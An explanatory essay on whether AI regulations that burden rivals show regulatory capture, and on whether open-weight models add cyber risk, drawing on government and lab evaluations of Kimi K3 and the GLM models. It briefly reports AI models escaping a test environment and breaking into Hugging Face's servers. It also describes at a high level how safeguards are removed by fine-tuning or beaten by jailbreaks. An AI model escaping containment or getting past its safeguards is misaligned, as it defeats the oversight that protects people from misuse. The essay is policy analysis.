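# When an AI rule burdens a developer's rivals because the rivals carry the risk

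## Why is a burden on rivals weak evidence of a bad motive?

Companies that build advanced AI models help shape the rules for those models by endorsing or opposing bills, funding campaign groups and publishing their own proposals. In the summer of 2026, for instance, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) endorsed different versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. A rule's proposer is the developer that drafts, promotes or endorses it. Nearly every rule costs money to obey, and the cost seldom falls evenly, so the proposer's competitors have good reason to ask who will pay.

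Rivals burdened by a rule often conclude that it exists to hurt them. They suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms within it, steers regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. He thought the goal was to shut out open-source competitors through rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

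These accusations may be correct, but people usually support them with weak evidence, namely that the rule would burden the rivals more than it burdens the proposer.

### The cost-incidence test

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up bearing a cost, whatever the wording of the law. Suppose a statute requires every AI developer to spend the same amount on audits, $5 million a year. That would be less than 0.01% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, but half of revenue for a start-up bringing in $10 million.

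The cost-incidence test is used to judge whether a firm that calls for regulation is sincere. The person applying it asks whether the costs would fall on the firm or on its rivals, and treats a burden on rivals as a sign that the firm wants protection from competition. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) is an example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told a television interviewer that he favoured thoughtful regulation of AI. The magazine replied that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded incumbents, because they can afford to comply with rules that would keep newcomers out. The article also disputes Amodei's forecasts of job losses, but its case that he is acting from self-interest is based on which firms can afford to comply.

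Amodei answered the accusation in August 2026 by writing that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", meaning those with the most capable models, while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain level of revenue or training spending, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei and his accuser disagree about which companies the rules burden, but both treat the answer as evidence of good or bad faith.

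### Why the test is reasonable

The suspicion has a sound basis in economics. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of hurting a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices to drive a rival out loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. A firm that makes its rival's production more expensive can benefit immediately, because the rival produces less and the firm can raise its price or take market share, even if the rival never leaves the market. This strategy doesn't require large financial reserves. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

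Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A measure that raises costs pays the dominant firm when

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly demand and the fringe's supply respond to price. The right-hand side is the amount by which the market price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output fixed. With half the market and both elasticities equal to one, a rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $3. The dominant firm then gains as long as the rule adds less than $3 to its own. This matters for the defence that a proposer would pay too. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it real money, provided its rivals pay enough more.

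Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed that laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays have two sets of supporters. Baptists back the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers back them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle (1983) argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that industry wants protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully constructed regulation can provide it while citizens believe its only aim is to serve them. R Street, a free-market think tank, has applied the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers.

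There is evidence that firms do behave this way. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, studied lobbying over a 2009 US bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. She used geographical data to estimate what the bill would cost different firms, and found that a firm was significantly more likely to lobby for it when its competitors faced high costs. In one clear case, Colorado's utilities opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. Xcel Energy, the largest of them, then found that the standard burdened its biggest competitors far more, as they ran older gas plants. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter standard, and nothing in Kennard's account suggests that new information about the climate had changed its position.

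The idea of "costly signals" also supports the test. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Such signals are informative because an insincere sender would rather avoid that loss. By the same reasoning, a developer asking for a rule that will mainly burden itself gives some reason to believe it is sincere.

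### When the rivals carry the risk

All of this explains why a firm seeking protection would favour rules that burden its rivals. It doesn't show how often a sincere firm would favour the same rules, which the test also requires.

A rule can burden a developer's rivals most because the rivals pose most of the danger. Kahn mentions periodic vehicle inspection as a regulation that most people accept. Owners of old cars with worn brakes pay most of the resulting repair bills. A company that sells new cars might well lobby for inspections and profit from them, but inspectors should still check for worn brakes.

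In an example from Kennard's own material, the aluminium producer Alcoa was among the loudest supporters of the 2009 carbon bill. Noranda Aluminum, one of its main American competitors, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. Alcoa had long-term contracts that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectric power, while Noranda's single smelter bought its electricity from a utility that burned coal almost exclusively. A carbon price would have cost Noranda more, which makes Alcoa look like a bootlegger on the cost-incidence test. But Noranda would have paid more because its metal caused more carbon emissions, and that holds even if Alcoa also wanted the market share, as Kennard thinks such firms do.

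Someone who infers a scheme against rivals only from the burden a rule puts on them may be wrong. How likely that mistake is in AI depends on which developers actually carry more of the risk.

Much of the argument concerns how developers release their models. A model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can contain them after release and that others can retrain them to get around their built-in safeguards. A closed model stays under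 its developer's control, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close an account, or change the safeguards after release, powers that the developer of an open-weight model gives up. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them, and because no one can withdraw the weights after release. Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours voluntary private oversight over a central regulator, made much the same technical point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), observing that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, frequently with very little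 computing power. Yet he also judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risk at the time, meaning the risk they added to what existing models and tools already made possible. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) goes further and denies that open-weight systems are inherently less secure.

Publishing weights is only one of the practices that could make a developer riskier than its competitors. A developer may also secure its systems poorly, so that outsiders steal a model or a model escapes during testing, or it may release models without testing them for dangerous abilities. Developers of both open and closed models can fail in these ways. Stout stresses that, five days after Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging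 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who claims that "the rivals carry the risk" therefore has to specify the risk, because which developers are riskier depends on the risk in question.

Honest proposers can also be expected to back rules that hurt their competitors, because a developer that believes publishing weights is dangerous will not publish its own. A rule against publishing then burdens its rivals but not the developer itself. Alternatively, a company that keeps its weights closed so it can charge for access has a strong incentive to see publication as dangerous. The burden falls on rivals in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. In the July 2026 dispute over open weights, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) covered, critics including Sacks gave the second explanation for Anthropic's position.

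### The error in numbers

An example with invented figures shows the size of the mistake. Suppose an observer thinks a proposer is equally likely to be motivated by protection from competition or by sincere concern about a risk, and that a protective rule burdens mainly rivals 90% of the time. It occasionally misses because firms misjudge the market or legislators amend the text. How far the observer should revise those even odds after seeing a burden on rivals then depends on how often a sincere rule would also burden mainly rivals.

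Suppose that of 200 proposed rules, 100 are protective and 100 are sincere. If developers are all about equally risky, a sincere rule might burden mainly the proposer's rivals only 20% of the time, which gives 20 such rules. If 90 of the protective rules also burden rivals, then about 82% of the 110 rules that do so are protective. Learning that a rule burdens rivals therefore raises the probability of a protective motive from 50% to about 82%. This is real evidence, and it is roughly what users of the cost-incidence test have in mind.

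Now suppose that the rivals carry most of the risk, so a sincere rule would burden them 80% of the time. The observer then sees 90 protective rules and 80 sincere ones that burden rivals, so about 53% of these rules are protective. The same observation now raises the probability that a rule is protective by about three percentage points.

Dividing one rate by the other shows how strong the evidence is. In the first case, a burden on rivals is 90/20 = 4.5 times as likely under a protective motive as under a sincere one. In the second, it is 90/80 = 1.125 times as likely. Multiplying an observer's starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A critic who starts out 80% confident that the motive is protection would go to about 95% in the first case and about 82% in the second. That critic may still be right to distrust the proposer. But in the second case, nearly all of the distrust was there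 before the critic considered who carries the burden, so it needs other support, such as the firm's record or its private communications.

Starting again from even odds, the probability of a protective motive drops to about 11% in the first case and 33% in the second if the proposer's rule does not fall mainly on its rivals. Accepting the burden is therefore still evidence against a protective motive when rivals carry the risk, but it is weaker evidence.

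This argument depends on the 80% figure, which is easy to abuse. If a proposer could establish it merely by asserting that its competitors are dangerous, no one would ever fail the test. For judging motive, the figure should reflect what an honest proposer would believe about the risk, and honest people can be wrong. A developer that sincerely overrates the danger of open weights will write rules that burden open-weight rivals just as surely as one that judges the danger correctly. An observer could therefore clear a firm of bad faith and still have strong reasons to reject its rule.

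Dividing motives into protective and sincere is a simplification. Most companies presumably have some of both, and even the people who work there may not know the proportions.

### Comparing developers of equal risk

When the rivals carry the risk, sincerity and protectionism both predict a burden on rivals. Better evidence comes from comparisons where the two predict different things. The question to ask is whether developers of equal risk, the proposer included, bear equal burdens. For each developer, one can write

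burden = (part explained by risk) + (part explained by identity)

The part of a developer's burden explained by risk is what any developer posing that much risk would bear. The part explained by identity is the extra burden a developer bears, or the burden it escapes, because of who it is. Under a risk-targeted rule, each developer's burden depends on the risk it poses, so the identity part is close to zero for everyone. A rival-targeted rule burdens competitors more than it burdens other developers who pose the same risk.

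The four developers below are imaginary, and so are the figures. Each point of risk "should" cost a developer $1 million a year.

| Developer | Risk (points) | Burden ($m a year) | Explained by risk | Explained by identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster: the proposer, closed | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Briar: closed rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clover: open-weight rival, very capable model | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
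| Dill: open-weight rival, small model | 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 |

A rule that followed risk exactly would have placed 83% of the cost on rivals ($15 million of $18 million). They actually bear 90% ($18 million of $20 million), which looks damning on the cost-incidence test but is only slightly more than their risk would justify. Clover has the largest bill and complains the loudest, but its bill is no evidence against Aster because it matches Clover's risk. The evidence against Aster comes from the three developers with a risk of 3. Aster pays $2 million, Briar pays $3 million and Dill pays $6 million, and that difference needs an explanation.

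The US Clean Air Act of 1977 is a real example of the same kind. As Yandle (1999) describes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, it required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers (equipment that cleans exhaust gases), whether the plant burned clean western coal or high-sulphur coal from the east. Interest groups tied to eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated. The burden depended on a plant's age and not on its fuel, so a regulator with the pollution figures could have found the mismatch between burden and pollution without asking what anyone in the coal industry wanted. Yandle lists other features that deserve a second look, including exemptions for existing producers and rules that require a particular technology when they could have required a result.

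The hardest part of this comparison is measuring risk, because the result depends on who assigns the scores. If Dill were given a 6, its surcharge would disappear. Any error in the risk scores also shows up in the identity column, where it looks like favouritism. Small discrepancies therefore prove little, and someone other than the proposer needs to assign the scores.

Burden is also hard to measure. Reason's complaint concerns what firms can afford, and a $3 million cost that Aster would barely notice might close Briar if Briar were a start-up. The two firms would bear the same burden in dollars, but Briar's would be much larger as a share of revenue. Exemptions for small firms, like those Amodei cites in Anthropic's defence, reduce that inequality. But they can create another if a small firm's model is as dangerous as a large firm's and only the large firm has to test it. Neither dollars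 nor share of revenue is the right measure for every purpose, but a critic should choose one before looking at the results.

### Motive, design and effect

People who call a rule protectionist may be describing its motive, its design or its effect. The motive is the proposer's reason for wanting the rule. The design is what the text ties the burden to, such as a test result, a tonne of emissions or a company's nationality. The effect is what happens to costs, prices and the number of competitors after the rule comes into force. The equal-risk comparison bears directly on design and effect, but only indirectly on motive.

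Sacks has separated motive from effect. On a podcast in March 2026, he suggested that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site sympathetic to his view. He considered the company's proposals a form of regulatory capture "regardless", because they create moats that new entrants will not be able to cross. R Street similarly argues that alliances between firms and safety advocates "need not be cynical", but that the results are the same either way.

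This argument is stronger than the accusation of bad faith because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It does require evidence that new entrants would bear a greater burden than their risk warrants, which the accusation often lacks. Without that evidence, every safety rule in an industry with uneven risks, including vehicle inspections, would count as regulatory capture.

People who disagree about nearly everything else can also agree about a rule's effect, without needing a theory of each other's motives. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition, but he opposed the ban and denied that such protection had ever been his goal. Stout, who is far more hostile than Amodei to controls on AI, thinks that restrictions on importing or exporting Chinese models would work chiefly as industrial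 protection.

The motive for backing a rule doesn't determine how well the rule is designed. Alcoa may have backed the carbon bill for selfish reasons, but a carbon price charges the same for a tonne of emissions whoever emitted it. A developer honestly afraid of open weights might ask for a rule that covers every open-weight model, including small ones that could not help anyone do serious harm, and its sincerity would not help Dill.

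A rule with a good purpose can also protect some companies from competition. In the early 1990s, US courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to save the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, and its first-quarter earnings in 1992 were up 81% on the year before. Yandle adds that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own land. Its motives may therefore not have been especially pure, but neither its motives nor its earnings are evidence about whether the owls needed the forest.

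Motive still matters in judging testimony, because AI developers know more about their models than legislators do. R Street warns that lawmakers who depend on that expertise can end up with rules that shift costs onto firms that weren't consulted. A self-interested proposer has a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risk and play down its own, so doubts about its motive are a good reason to discount what it says about the danger of open weights. They are a much weaker reason to reject the claim itself, because other people can investigate it. Amodei, whose company has an obvious stake in the answer, has said that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk, and that the question should not be decided in advance.

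## Does publishing a model's weights create a risk that closed models do not?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the use of several safety measures, including recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the weights, but existing copies would keep working.

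The host of a closed model can also fix a fault for everyone at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Their framework carries some weight in this dispute because Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models.

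A developer also cannot monitor people who run its model on their own computers. This makes the harm from open-weight models hard to measure, because the developer has no record of attacks planned on those computers.

Closed models usually come with separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harm. An open-weight developer can publish such filters with its model, but a user who has the weights can simply leave them switched off. The filters still help companies that want to build a safe product, and they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

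Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so an open-weight release includes it, but it often doesn't last. Casper and colleagues note that users have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that current off-the-shelf protections typically fail against the range of changes that someone with the weights can make. Most attackers don't need the skill to make those changes, because one capable group can publish an altered copy for others to use.

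Users can sometimes get either open-weight or closed models to drop a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. Some developers also let customers retrain closed models through an API, which can override the safeguards too. Publishing weights therefore makes it easier to misuse a model by getting past its refusals, but this was already possible with closed models. The larger difference is that a closed model's developer can respond to problems it finds after release, which an open-weight developer mostly can't do.

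Some of the resulting harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This doesn't require the world's most capable model, so an open-weight model can trail the best closed ones and still be dangerous for some purposes. For other risks, publication may make little difference. Tse and colleagues exclude the risk of humans losing control of AI from their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

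### Tests of hacking ability

A given model is therefore easier to misuse once its weights are public. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay against restricting open models, concedes this. But open-weight developers don't release the same models as their closed competitors, so the risk also depends on what their models can do.

Most of the recent public evidence on whether publishing weights creates an additional risk concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.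 The model tries to turn each one into a working attack, or exploit, and earns credit for milestones along the way. The most serious milestone is running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker hijack the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts.

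Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model most capable at hacking. It was a long way behind the leading closed models:

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models, system safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
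| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The agencies switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and gives little information about what a criminal could get from each of them.

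The agencies took Kimi K3's single complete run as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The Decoder linked Kimi K3's shortfall to allegations of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

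CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) looked more closely at safeguards. For that study, CAISI left the US models' safeguards on, as ordinary users would find them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, including when CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the requests had no openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, so this result doesn't establish that the answers were accurate enough to help anyone.

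These figures probably understate how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse, because CAISI tried only prompts and left the model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tried to hijack it with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks worked. The tests of Z.ai's model therefore give mixed evidence on whether open models are unsafe.

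UK AISI also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some suited to technically minded novices to others that require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months earlier. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders even when it came out.

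UK AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run at the network attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

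UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It also warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### GLM-5.3

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

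Anthropic had been even more cautious with Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, a team at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it too could build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The team also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, whereas the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as close in ability.

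Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and chose the attacks, so its comparison with Claude needs outside confirmation. Other testers have broadly confirmed its other findings. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to Fasano and colleagues. Irregular, a security research firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

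Estimates of the remaining gap differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, that predates Mythos Preview. Anthropic's exploit tests suggest a smaller gap. The index combines several kinds of hacking test, so a model that is unusually good at building exploits could do better on Anthropic's tests than on the index.

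The most concrete demonstration came from another Epoch AI team. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers, when attackers can study the fix to learn what was broken. The team used GLM-5.3 to do this for Firefox, with only the information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, on top of more than $100,000 to set up and refine the experiment. The team spent a similar sum on Chrome and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also used a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it.

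No safeguard stopped them, though they had described the work as a security exercise. They paid to use GLM-5.3 through commercial services, including Z.ai's own, where the provider can screen requests and block customers. The experiment would presumably have gone the same way if Z.ai had offered the same service without publishing the weights. So the ease of the attack is evidence of weak safeguards more than of a danger in open weights. Publication matters afterwards, because Z.ai can tighten the safeguards on its own service but can't control the copies that other people already have.

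### Capability, access and safeguards

Residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are counted, depends on at least two things. As a rough approximation,

residual risk = (harm possible without safeguards) × (share of harmful attempts that get through)

Suppose a very capable closed model could do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 95% of attempts. Its residual risk is 5 units. An open-weight model that could do 40 units of harm and has no working safeguards has a residual risk of 40, eight times as high, despite being much less capable. A small open-weight model that could do 3 units of harm is less risky than either. If the closed developer is careless and its safeguards stop only half of attempts, its model's residual risk is 50, the highest of all.

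The figures are invented, and the formula omits some factors. Safeguards that stop an amateur may not stop a professional. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and technical skill to run or modify, which is why Tse and colleagues think the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But the example shows why a developer's decision to publish weights isn't enough to judge its risk. A rule that applied to all open-weight models and no closed ones would be over-inclusive, meaning that it would cover cases without the risk, such as the small model. It would also be under-inclusive, because it would leave out cases with the same risk or more, such as the careless closed developer.

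In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weaker safeguards than the leading American closed models and was also less capable. A rule based only on capability would have put most of its burden on the American developers. Moonshot might have carried the most if the rule had been based on what a determined user could extract from each product. The joint assessment doesn't settle which developers should carry more of the burden, because the agencies didn't run the American models on the same tasks with their safeguards on.

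A good argument for measuring what users can extract is that if a developer can't rely on filters, monitoring or account bans after release, the release has to be safe enough without them. Tse and colleagues accept this, and recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to test what a skilled outsider could get out of the weights by modifying them, not just how the model behaves as released.

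Z.ai helped to write that recommendation, which would burden it more than its closed competitors. Because Z.ai was speaking against its own commercial interest, the recommendation is better evidence than the same statement from Anthropic would be. The framework is voluntary, though, and Z.ai may have had its reputation or its regulators in mind. Still, closed developers clearly aren't the only ones who say that open weights call for a lower threshold.

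### What does each release add?

Defenders of open models often reply that only a release's marginal risk should count:

marginal risk = (risk with the release) − (risk without it)

Marginal risk is a sound idea, and it rules out some bad arguments. If a model explains how to pick a lock no better than a library book does, publishing the model adds almost no risk. Tse and colleagues make marginal risk part of their own method, which has lighter requirements for models well below the frontier. They also cite a finding that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

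How much risk Kimi K3 added depends on what attackers could have used without it. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, is a better comparison than the American closed models. Those models were already far better at hacking, but the agencies tested them with system safeguards off, and an attacker couldn't use them in that form. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, so Kimi K3 did add some risk. To estimate the harm from those six extra steps, one would also need to know how many attackers needed help with them and couldn't get it elsewhere.

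Marginal risk also has a weakness if each model is compared only with the level of risk just before its release. Small increases add up, as Tse and colleagues warn, citing the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises total risk by less than 10% over the existing level, and each new model raises it by 8%. Every model passes, but after 12 releases the risk is 1.08¹² ≈ 2.5 times what it was at the start.

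A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the risk at a fixed date, but the burden would then fall on later developers. Suppose each model raises the risk by 8% and the limit is a doubling of the original risk. The first nine models pass (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.0, just under the limit) and the tenth fails, although it adds the same percentage as the others. The tenth developer fails partly because of risk that the other nine created, and those nine might be happy to propose such a limit. Tse and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which developers periodically review whether the combined trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

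The risk doesn't necessarily accumulate. It can also fall, because people repair software and improve their defences between releases. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested the worst fears. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the result would have looked more like existing trouble speeding up than a sudden jump in risk.

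A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

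A surge in vulnerability disclosures doesn't prove much, because defenders disclose vulnerabilities too and may just be doing their jobs. A month without known attacks using GLM-5.3 also proves little, because nobody can see what people do with a downloaded copy. Still, Lambert is right that those who predicted disaster from open-weight models this strong made a testable claim. By the end of October, events hadn't clearly confirmed it.

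### The case for openness

Open weights can also make people safer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A defender can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it to its software and keep using it even if a supplier changes its terms. Even Fasano and colleagues, whose employer competes with Z.ai, say GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

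Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports his point about attackers' speed, since GLM-5.3 built each exploit in less than two days, and one in only 12 hours. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview also shows that defenders can benefit from a powerful model without the developer publishing it. But a restricted release helps only the defenders the developer selects, who may not include a small hospital or a software volunteer. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

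The argument from inspection seems stronger. Outsiders who have the weights can look for hidden faults and check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to query Z.ai's service. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, its weights weren't yet out, and the way the model was hosted restricted them to a selection of their tests. A government that wants to know how dangerous a foreign company's model is may find out more if the company publishes the weights.

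One reply is that developers can give auditors and researchers special access without publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues think such arrangements, which include access for vetted researchers and downloads restricted to approved users, preserve many of the benefits of openness. But in all of these arrangements the developer or another gatekeeper decides who gets access, and a company with something to hide has a reason to keep out inspectors who might find it. Legislators could require access for independent auditors, which would remove much of this problem for closed models.

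Open models also provide competition. AI Frontiers warns that keeping them behind the frontier would leave users, businesses and public agencies dependent on a few large companies. It counts over 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, and argues that people who know a particular field are best placed to adapt a model to it. They can also do so without sending confidential data to the developer. These benefits are real, but most of them don't improve safety, and low prices help criminals as well as legitimate users. Legislators should weigh the competition lost by restricting open weights against the risk added by permitting them.

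AI Frontiers also objects to relying on the developer's safeguards as the main defence. Banks block fraudulent payments, security companies repair software, and suppliers of biological materials can screen their customers. If these measures work, a model without safeguards may do little damage. That is a good reason to strengthen the measures, whether models are open or closed. The essay, published in August 2025, also stated that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. After Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, that is no longer a safe assumption about hacking.

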